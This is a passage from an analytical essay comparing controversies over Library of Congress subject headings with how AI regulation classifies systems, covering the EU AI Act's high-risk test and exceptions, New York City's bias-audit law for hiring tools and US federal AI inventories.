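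The changes also took a long time. According to Knowlton, the Library replaced "Negroes" in 1975, the subdivision "Race question" in 1982 and "Jewish question" in 1984, and it kept "Mixed bloods", a subdivision used for American Indians, until 1991. Changes became quicker after the catalogue moved to computers in 1986. Knowlton's comparison cannot show how many changes would have happened without Berman, since other librarians were making similar demands and ordinary usage was changing too.

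### "Illegal aliens"

In 1980 the Library of Congress created the heading "Aliens, Illegal", and in 1993 changed it to "Illegal aliens". The Los Angeles Times (2016) describes how a Dartmouth College student named Padilla kept finding the phrase during her research and raised it with a campus immigration group. The students appealed to the Library in 2014, and that autumn Dartmouth formally proposed "Undocumented immigrants" as a replacement.

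The Library refused to replace "illegal aliens" with "undocumented immigrants". It gave two reasons in a later decision, which Taylor (2016) reproduced in full. First, it said the phrases were not synonyms, because some of the people concerned did not intend to immigrate and many had documents of some kind. Second, it said legal reference works such as *Black's Law Dictionary* also used "illegal aliens". The first reason was better, because a new name that covers different people also changes which books belong under it. The second was weaker, because a library does not have to use a phrase just because lawyers do.

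In January 2016 the council of the American Library Association joined the call for "Undocumented immigrants". The Library's specialists met in February and rejected that wording again, but they agreed that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative. On March 22 the Library announced that it would replace "illegal aliens" with two headings used together, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". These described an act as unauthorised rather than a person as illegal. The Library would also change "Aliens" to "Noncitizens", partly because some readers took the old word to mean beings from other planets.

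Members of Congress objected to the Library of Congress's decision to drop the subject heading "Illegal aliens," and Library Journal's *Library of Congress Drops Illegal Alien Subject Heading, Provokes Backlash Legislation* (2016) reported efforts to reverse it through legislation. On May 16 a group of lawmakers wrote to the acting Librarian of Congress with a request to restore the heading. According to infoDOCKET (2016), a House committee voted the same week to tell the Library not to cancel the headings. The Library surveyed the public about the changes and then backed down.

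The Library of Congress finally replaced "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" on November 12, 2021. Its 2016 plan had used "Unauthorized immigration" for the second heading. The American Library Association praised the decision in *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021), although its council had asked for a different replacement. Other librarians complained that the new headings still included the word "illegal".

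The dispute also changed the Library's procedures. Congress passed a statute requiring the Library to be transparent about how it approves headings. In 2017 the Library issued an instruction that proposed headings should use neutral, unbiased terms (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026, *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*), but the instruction does not define "neutral".

### Waiting for the books

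The Library normally accepts a new heading only if published works need it, a requirement called literary warrant. A cataloguer who proposes a heading must cite a work in hand. They can also cite sources such as reviews, blogs and social media as evidence of user warrant, meaning the words that people familiar with the subject use.

Warrant has a sensible purpose, which is to help keep a list short by excluding headings that nobody would use. Star and Bowker (1998), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on classification, describe the trade-off that the designers of the ICD faced. A list that did justice to all the terms medical workers use around the world would be too long and unwieldy for a doctor filling in a form, who needs a short one.

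Literary warrant also delays new headings. An author has to write about something new, a publisher has to bring out the book and a library has to acquire it. A cataloguer must then notice that no heading fits, and the Library of Congress must approve a new one. Programs that generate pictures from written descriptions became widely popular in 2022, but "AI art" was still only a proposal in the Library's *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH* (2025), with comments open until April 1, 2026. Its record number begins with 2023, which suggests that somebody had drafted the heading more than two years earlier. Warrant does not explain all of the delay, because the Library suspended most work on proposals in 2025 while it moved its catalogue to a new system.

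A subject can have many books written about it and still lack a heading. The Library added "Extraterrestrial beings" only in 2007, more than a century after H. G. Wells published *The War of the Worlds*. Cataloguers presumably used other headings until someone proposed that one.

An AI regulator who adopted a strict rule of this kind would be in a worse position than a librarian. A book on a new subject reaches the library whether or not a heading exists for it, so the librarian can see that a heading is missing. If companies have to report incidents only in existing categories, the evidence for a new category may never reach the regulator. Something like user warrant would help if the regulator also accepted evidence from researchers and people who complained.

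Ample warrant does not guarantee a heading. In 2024 a group of librarians proposed "White flight", the movement of white residents away from areas that are becoming more racially mixed. They cited Kevin Kruse's *White Flight*, a history of Atlanta, and three reference works. The Library replied that it had no pattern of headings that combined a migration with its social causes, and that starting one might conflict with its preference for neutral terms. Cataloguers pointed to two existing headings, "Great Migration" and "Amenity migration". The Library could perhaps have dismissed the first as the name of a single historical event, but the second is hard to dismiss. Bailund and colleagues report that the Library did not respond.

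The Library's 2008 refusal of the heading "Water scarcity" is closer to the problem of AI categories. It preferred "Water-supply", which requires no judgement about whether there is enough water, but a reader who wants books about shortages has to look through everything on water supply. Similarly, a register with a category for credit scoring, but no way to mark systems that discriminate, would show how many credit-scoring systems exist but not which ones do harm.

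Bailund and colleagues, who want equity to replace neutrality as the standard, collected proposals that the Library refused from July 2005 to December 2024. Because they selected refusals, their examples cannot show how often the Library accepts such proposals. It refused "White privilege" in 2011 and 2016, for instance, but accepted a version of it in 2022.

### Renaming a lake in eight days

The Library can also change headings with very little warrant. On February 18, 2025, it announced that it would replace the headings for the Gulf of Mexico and the mountain Denali with "America, Gulf of" and "McKinley, Mount (Alaska)", following an executive order by President Trump. The name "Gulf of America" was then less than a month old. The Library closed comments the same day, although cataloguers usually have three weeks to comment. In a letter published on Stephen's Lighthouse, the American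 Library Association's committee on subject analysis objected that the changes were based on politics rather than literary warrant.

Lake Ontario followed in 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies on August 27 to call it Lake America. The Library scheduled the change on September 3 and approved it on September 11, as the cataloguer Violet Fox recounts in ACRLog's *Library of Congress* (2026). The Library allowed no comments on the change, although people could comment on that month's ordinary proposals until September 21, according to its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH* (2026).

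The Library of Congress justified this in its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2* (2026) by citing a 1947 law on standardising place names across federal departments. The Library generally follows the US Board on Geographic Names, so the new name was not a surprise. But it also instructs cataloguers in its manual to consult other authorities, and Fox notes that it departs from the board elsewhere, for example by using "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom".

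Readers can still find books about the lake under "Lake Ontario", because the Library kept that name as a cross-reference. The change may matter more for other libraries, many of which import the Library's records automatically and so adopt its new names by default. Canada's national library refused, and on September 25 it announced its own heading for Lake Ontario (Librarianship.ca, *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”*, 2026). The editor of the Online Books Page, an internet catalogue, wrote on Everybody's Libraries that he would also keep the old name, since few readers would search for the new one and his software could translate between the two. A library without such software or staff has less choice, and a government that borrowed another country's AI categories could be in the same position.

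### One book, classified twice

Dewey's scheme is largely a list of subjects. The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published his Colon Classification in 1933. A cataloguer using it instead describes a book on several independent facets and joins the results into one number. Ranganathan's five facets were personality (the main thing the book is about), matter (materials or properties), energy (actions or processes), space and time.

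A standard textbook example is a work on research into treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays in India in 1950. Under Ranganathan's scheme, the cataloguer starts from the main class, medicine, and fills in the facets:

| Facet | Value for this book |
|---|---|
| Personality | Lungs |
| Matter | Tuberculosis; X-rays |
| Energy | Treatment; research |
| Space | India |
| Time | 1950 |

A cataloguer using Dewey would look for the closest subject on the list, probably tuberculosis, at 616.995. Someone browsing the books on radiotherapy would then miss this one. Dewey also has tables from which cataloguers can add a place or a period to a number, but the main subject has to be on the list already. Ranganathan's cataloguer can combine existing values to describe a subject that nobody foresaw, such as the use of X-rays on a different disease.

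Even with facets, a printed book needs one place on the shelf, so the shelves group books by the first facet in the classification number and scatter books that share only the others. A computer can search by any facet, but only if the scheme includes it. More facets also mean more chances for error, which is a problem for the OECD's five-dimension framework too. If a cataloguer gets each of five facets right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

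The replacement for "Illegal aliens" used a little of Ranganathan's method. One heading now describes the people and another describes the act. A cataloguer can combine them or use either alone.

### Correcting the categories, or explaining them

Berman usually responded to a bad heading by suggesting a better one. Hope Olson, a scholar of library classification, extended the criticism to the structure of whole schemes. Star and Bowker describe an article in which Olson identifies Western and often sexist assumptions in Dewey's scheme and proposes treating the classification of neglected subjects as a kind of map-making. Both Olson and Berman showed what a scheme leaves out as a step towards changing it.

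The librarian Emily Drabinski argued in 2013 that no correction to a library catalogue can be final, because people's identities, and the words for them, keep changing. She concluded that librarians should teach readers to recognise the catalogue as a biased text. Junginger and Dörk (2021), in *Categorizing Queer Identities*, take her to mean that libraries should even keep discriminatory headings, so that readers will think about the discrimination behind them.

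The history of the headings supports Drabinski on the first point. The Library replaced "Cripples" with "Handicapped" and later with "People with disabilities". In 1975 it replaced "Negroes" with a term that it later changed to "African Americans". But the need for later corrections is a poor reason not to make one now, because readers have to use the catalogue in the meantime.

Junginger and Dörk also object that a reader who already thinks homosexuality abnormal will hardly be troubled to find books on it filed under sexual deviance. They did not test this on readers, but it is plausible, and many people who search a catalogue from home never speak to a librarian.

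A library can follow much of Drabinski's advice while still correcting its headings. The Library's entry for Lake Ontario includes the former name and the month of the change, so readers can see that a choice was made and when. An AI regulator could publish a similar history for each of its categories. The regulator would still have to correct the categories, because explaining why they leave out some systems does not get those systems tested.

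## How does the EU AI Act decide that a use is high-risk?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few practices and, among the uses it allows, regulates "high-risk" AI systems most heavily. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what product it belongs to or what its provider says it is for. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the system under its own authority.

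Providers classify their own systems by working through four questions:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines the term?
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess?
3. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III of the Act?
4. If it is in Annex III, does an exception in Article 6(3) apply?

If the answer to the second question is yes, the system is high-risk and the exceptions cannot change that, because they apply only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III.

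Two documents from 2026 affect how providers judge whether a use is high-risk. On May 19 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contains dozens of worked examples. The draft was published for public comment, so the final guidelines may differ, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act.

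### AI systems and regulated products

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that only follows rules somebody wrote out in full generally doesn't qualify. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) point out in *Self-Service or Not?* that the guidelines don't define that phrase.

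A system must meet the Act's definition of an AI system to count as high-risk, however much harm it can do. A fixed formula that wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people does not meet that definition.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product has to undergo a "third-party conformity assessment", in which an outside body checks it against the law. The Annex I laws include those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

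The 2026 amendment rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment also lists task categories that do not make something a safety component on their own, such as user assistance, service efficiency, convenience and quality control. A component that performs one of these tasks still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

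Suppose a program decides which lift to send to which floor, and its task is service efficiency. The program is a safety component if a fault could move the lift while the doors are open, but not if the worst a fault can do is keep people waiting. This rule is better than a list of tasks alone, because you can't tell much from a component's label about what happens when it breaks. But it requires the provider to work out how the product can fail.

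The European Union also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but in Section B sectors, such as aviation, most of them apply through the sector's own laws. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. An AI safety component in a factory machine can therefore still be high-risk, but most of the manufacturer's resulting duties will be in the machinery law.

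### Eight areas and the provider's description

Article 6(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III groups these uses into eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding on admissions; evaluating what students have learned |
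| Employment | Recruiting people; monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Deciding who is eligible for public benefits; scoring a person's credit |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing risks from people who want to enter; helping to examine asylum applications |
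| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing the outcome of elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a use listed in Annex III. The list has no "other" category, and only a formal amendment can add to it. The European Commission defends this as a way to spare most systems in the eight areas unnecessary burdens.

The provider decides whether a system matches by looking at its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as shown in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The same program for scoring short essays is therefore high-risk if its provider sells it to employers for screening applicants, but not if the provider sells it to a magazine for sorting readers' stories.

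An employer might buy the magazine's version and use it on job applicants anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The law therefore covers this case, but regulators will learn of the new use only if the employer recognises that it has changed the system's purpose, or if somebody complains.

The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help in such cases, for instance by sharing technical documents and known ways the system fails. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so presumably many will. The draft guidelines have a separate rule for the harder case of products that their makers present as suitable for almost anything.

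A high-risk system stays high-risk when a human reviewer is added. Under the draft guidelines, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. This rule seems right because the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight removed the status, any provider that met the requirement would no longer be subject to it.

Human review can also have little effect on the outcome. One of the draft's examples is a tool that runs background checks on job applicants and sorts them into risk levels. A person formally reviews the results, but an applicant marked "high risk" may in practice be rejected before anyone opens the file. The OECD's framework records human involvement separately, on a scale of autonomy, whereas in the EU's test it matters only later, as evidence that a system's own task is minor enough for an exception.

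### Consequential uses outside the list

Some uses that Annex III leaves out can seriously affect people. The European Commission explains several of these omissions in its draft.

The Act lists scoring a person's credit as a high-risk use, but not scoring a company's. The draft guidelines also exclude a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business, if it uses only business data. This fits poorly with another paragraph of the draft, which treats sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. The draft also excludes assessments of an owner who personally backs a company loan, on the ground that the company is the main beneficiary. The owner still loses their income if the bank refuses the loan and the business closes.

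Annex III's law enforcement category covers certain systems that police use, or that others use on their behalf. An accounting firm that runs software to detect money laundering does so to meet its own legal obligation, so the software is not high-risk under that category. A client whom the software wrongly flags could still come under suspicion.

A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not on the Act's high-risk list, because it only confirms that the traveller is who they claim to be. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification and is high-risk. A system that follows someone by their red scarf is not high-risk under the biometric entry, because a scarf is not biometric data, though the difference may be small for the person being followed.

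A program that ranks vacancies for a candidate is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses if the candidate runs it and nobody else sees the results. The Commission reasons that this happens outside the employer's control and outside the recruitment process. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to job seekers is high-risk. Yet either program, if biased, could steer women towards worse-paid jobs.

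Annex III also lists life and health insurance but no other kind, so a system that prices car insurance is not high-risk under that entry.

Most of these boundaries depend on who uses the system, on whose behalf, or with what data. Those facts are easier to establish in advance than the harm a system will cause, which helps companies that need to know their duties before they sell a system. But they are an imperfect guide to harm. The list omits some uses because they are less dangerous, and others because the danger comes from an actor or a type of data it does not mention.

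### Four exceptions, sorted by task

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). Annex III classifies systems by use, and these conditions then classify them by task. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
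| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing past hiring for bias, using anonymised data | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

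The reasoning behind the exceptions is that a system doing one of these tasks typically does not materially influence a decision. If a system meets one of the conditions, the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. The law treats it as posing no significant risk, in the Commission's words "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

This is a reasonable assumption for most clerical tasks, but clerical mistakes can have large effects. Detecting duplicates is one of the Act's own examples of a narrow procedural task, yet a program that removes duplicate job applications could mistake two people with the same name for one, and the second applicant would lose any chance of the job. The Commission reduces this danger by telling providers to read the exceptions narrowly and by adding limits to its examples that the label "narrow procedural task" does not include.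 In the visa example, the system may mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide any documents.

The categories also overlap. A preparatory task comes before an assessment, while a narrow procedural task can come before or during one, so some tasks qualify as both. The draft exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database as a "narrow procedural task", but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either exception would exempt the tool, so the mistake does not change the outcome. It does suggest that even the officials who drew the boundary have trouble keeping it in mind. The OECD's experts had similar trouble with their own task list.

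None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, as EU data protection law defines it, is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve judging them or predicting anything about them. Assessing the risk of a shipping container is not profiling if the system evaluates the goods and not a person.

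The profiling override covers everyone whose data the system evaluates, including the people making the decisions. In one of the draft's examples, a system detects departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, a task that could qualify for an exception. But the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

### A recruitment tool that gains new functions

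Suppose a company sells employers a tool for handling job applications. The first version files them by the date they arrived. Sorting by a date stamp needs only a fixed rule, so this version may not be an AI system. If it uses a trained model to read dates from scanned letters, it probably is one, and its purpose is connected with recruitment. But filing by date is a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt from the high-risk category.

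The second version also summarises each application. The European Commission's draft guidelines contain no example of a tool that summarises CVs, but they cover several similar functions. Converting file formats, sorting degrees into standard categories and organising CV information for a search can all be exempt. Assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the job is high-risk, and so is producing a profile of their competence that affects who makes the shortlist.

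Whether the tool is high-risk therefore depends on what the summaries contain. A summary such as "Nurse in Lyon, 2015 to 2021; ward manager, 2021 to 2025" only restates facts, while "Experienced nurse, but probably lacks the leadership this post needs" evaluates the applicant. The second summary also involves profiling, so the provider could not rely on any exception.

A wholly factual summary can still favour one applicant. If the tool mentions one nurse's award and omits another's, the recruiter will think the second nurse weaker. A tool that chooses facts to suit a particular vacancy in effect sorts the contents of the CV into useful and less useful, and the draft does not accept that sorting as a narrow procedural task. Such a tool is therefore probably already high-risk, even though it does not score anyone. A tool that fills in the same fixed fields for every applicant has a much stronger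 case for an exception.

The third version ranks the applicants by suitability and is clearly high-risk. The draft lists ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override the results. The filing function also loses its exemption when it works as part of the ranking tool, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

This tool becomes high-risk when it starts to rank applicants, or earlier, at the summarising step, if the summaries judge applicants or select facts relevant to the vacancy. The provider would then have to classify the product again, even though an employer might see only a software update.

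### What the provider has to do and file

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure. After selling it, the provider must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. Some deployers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

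The provider must also confirm that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside body to confirm this. The company that sells the ranking tool will therefore decide whether the tool is high-risk and then check its compliance itself.

The provider of an exempt system has none of these duties but must document the exemption. Before selling the system, the provider must write an assessment that sets out the intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not perform profiling. The provider must keep this assessment, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database.

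The 2026 amendment kept the registration but deleted two items from the form, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still includes the intended purpose and the exception the provider relies on. A reader of the database could learn that a company considers its recruitment tool a "narrow procedural task", but not the company's reasons for thinking so.

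This saving is not worthwhile, because the provider has to write down its reasons anyway and could copy a short summary into the form with little effort. Without that summary, researchers and job applicants will not be able to judge the reasons for exempting a recruitment tool, whereas critics of the Library of Congress could judge its reasons for refusing a heading. Once national authorities have some reason to investigate, they can still ask for the full assessment, order a provider to comply and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

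A system with no listed use, such as one that prices car insurance, does not need even this short entry.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, and a year later for those that are high-risk because of Annex I, which covers regulated products. The amendment postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

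Systems already on the market when the rules start will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. If a company launches its ranking tool for private employers in November 2027 and never changes the design significantly, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030.

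The EU's database will therefore probably show a smaller first-year jump than the AIDS figures did in 1993, because many existing products will be exempt from the new rules until their providers redesign them. An official who reads the yearly totals could mistake the gradual addition of these products for growth in the use of high-risk AI.

### How reliably can people apply the test?

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems from a range of company functions. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not classify the remaining 40% or so. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

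The appliedAI study used a draft of the law from before the exceptions in Article 6(3) were final, and its sample was not meant to represent every AI system in Europe. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how many systems would be unclear today, but it does show how much a forecast of the Act's reach could depend on borderline cases.

Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested the final text of the 2024 Act. They turned the classification rules into an online questionnaire with definitions and examples, and recruited 78 employees of a global company with over 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and the other 67 used the questionnaire alone.

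Twenty-one of the 67 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether the system falls under one of 20 EU product laws and needs an outside assessment. To answer it, an engineer has to know the scope and procedures of laws that may be unrelated to their work. In the observed group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey agreed that they felt confident using the questionnaire alone.

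The researchers measured difficulty and confidence, not how often people classified systems correctly. An earlier study they mention focused on accuracy but used a draft of the Act. The true error rate could be higher than the 31% who reported trouble, because some mistakes go unnoticed. For example, an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law may apply that definition without realising that the AI Act defines it differently. Some people in the observed group also answered the question about banned practices by imagining how somebody might misuse their system, when they should have considered its intended purpose.

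People found the test easier when their system had a clear purpose and settled functions. Those with broad or unfinished systems often struggled, which fits the OECD's survey results.

These participants also had more help than many providers will have. The questionnaire explained legal terms, gave examples and offered an expert's contact details, although only 9% of the 67 clicked on the contact option. But the researchers collected their data before the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 and May 2026. The new examples should make ordinary recruitment tools easier to classify. They will probably help less with the question about product law, which is difficult because providers must know what the other laws require.

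## What do registers, audits and incident databases actually record?

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and several groups of researchers have since searched for the audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) came into force in July 2023, after two delays. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for differences by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and notify applicants ten business days before using the tool. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

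### How an employer can leave the category

The law covers software whose output, such as a score or a ranking, an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its rules. An employer is covered only if it does at least one of these things:

- relies on the output alone
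- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

The EU's test depends on what a provider says its system is for, which outsiders can often read in the sales material. Two employers using identical software can have different duties under New York's test, because it depends on how much weight each employer gives a score, which outsiders can't see.

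The weighting rule also has odd results, as these invented examples show.

| How the employer weighs its criteria | Is the score the heaviest? |
|---|---|
| Score 34%, interview 33%, references 33% | Yes, so the law applies |
| Score 50%, interview 50% | No |
| Score 40%, interview 30%, references 30% | Yes, so the law applies |
| Score 40%, "human assessment" (interview and references) 60% | No |

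A score that counts for a third of the decision can require an audit while one that counts for half does not. An employer may therefore avoid an audit by describing its criteria differently, even if it would hire exactly the same people. This doesn't work if the score alone decides who gets an interview, because the employer then relies solely on it at that stage. The city's rules give early résumé screening as an example that needs an audit.

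Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, applies a different test. It covers output that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). An employer who gives a score 40% of the weight would struggle to deny that the score is a substantial factor, however it groups the other criteria. But the law requires notices to applicants and employees, not audits, so it will not produce public figures on bias despite its broader coverage.

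### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The employers were likely to hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for jobs such as warehouse work.

A missing audit has several possible explanations, so the roughly 95% of these employers without one did not necessarily break the law. The table adapts the explanations Wright and colleagues list.

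| Why nobody can find an audit | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes, if its tool is covered |
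| It posted the audit somewhere obscure | Probably, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

Another innocent explanation for a missing notice is that the employer sent it by email or post, where the students would not have seen it because they did not submit applications.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term for what the public knows rather than what the employer has done. Researchers can count the employers who comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

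The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were no doubt right, but outsiders could not check. Another employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also given the tools up. In those cases the record is empty because the employer no longer uses the tool. Applicants may not be better off, though, since no law requires employers to publish the biases of human recruiters.

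### What a published audit leaves out

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the highest such share for any group. As a rule of thumb, US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

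Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but the researchers doubted that nearly all the tools were fair. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained low ratios. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio could help someone sue them, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

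The calculation also leaves out people whose sex or race the employer does not know. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), a ratio of 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If 50 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 out of 440, and the ratio to 0.75. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in the real audits too.

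Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's example includes one ratio below 0.8, for Native American and Alaska Native women, and the rule would let an auditor omit it. The rule has a statistical reason, since selecting just one more of this group's 17 applicants would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 0.90. But Wright and colleagues found that employers had used the rule to omit a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for Indigenous people.

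The audits are hard to count because the city keeps no public collection of them. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, an early report for a legal publication, mentions five companies with published results. Wright and colleagues found 14 employers' reports within a month of the law taking effect. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The counts differ partly because some people searched harder than others. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one and any evidence of change.

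Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is suggestive, but that software often uses AI, though not always, and only some of it would be covered.

### The city inspected the employers it could see

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

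How the city chose those 32 companies matters more than the disagreement about them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took them from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and that they were on those lists because they had already published audits. The city could therefore find faulty audits this way, but not employers that had never posted one.

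Complaints were supposed to fill that gap. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had received few. But when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls were misrouted, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know when software has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

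The commissioner had also told the council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination. The city's technology office had agreed to help, but the department did not consistently consult it on whether the law covered a tool.

The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was true but uninformative, given how it had looked for non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It cited a lack of resources, which was fair because it had received no new money for this law.

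WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the agency now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If more audits appear in 2027, the reason may be fear of inspection rather than wider use of the software.

### Federal inventories before and after a change of category

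American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their own AI uses. These inventories have an advantage over New York's scheme because agencies list a use whether or not it is risky and record its risk category separately. Readers can therefore see which uses an agency considers harmless and dispute that judgment. However, the intelligence agencies do not publish inventories, and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses.

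In memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to identify "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of AI. A system that helps decide who receives benefits could affect rights, and one that controls a dam could affect safety. In April 2025, memorandum M-25-21 replaced both labels with a single "high-impact" category.

The core of the test changed less than the names. Both memoranda define covered uses by whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Both list uses that agencies should presume to be covered, but let an agency's chief AI officer decide that a listed use does not meet the definition. An agency can also argue that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" because its staff mainly rely on something else, the same argument that New York's weighting rule allows.

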